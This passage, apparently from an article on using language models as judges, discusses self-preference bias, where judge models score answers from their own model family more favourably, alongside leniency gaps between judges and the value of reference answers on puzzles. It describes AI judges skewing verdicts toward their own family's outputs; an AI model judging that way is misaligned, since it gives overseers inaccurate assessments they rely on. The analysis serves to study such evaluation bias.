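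That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 1.4-point bonus amounts to about 17 verdicts out of more than 1,200, and the paper gives no margin of error. The result also may not hold for longer work, where references help less. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

Weaker judges made larger errors on the puzzles but didn't favour answers from their own model families. On answers from open models, Llama 3.1 8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter, whichever family had written the answers.

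A judge from another company would still need reference answers. Of the 193 puzzles for which every model returned an answer, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 45. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 33 of those 45, or 73%, compared with 28% of all 193. The two models may have given different wrong answers to the same puzzle, and some puzzles are hard for every model, including 17 that all nine models failed. But without a reference, Opus 5.5 would be judging most of GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes on puzzles it had also failed.
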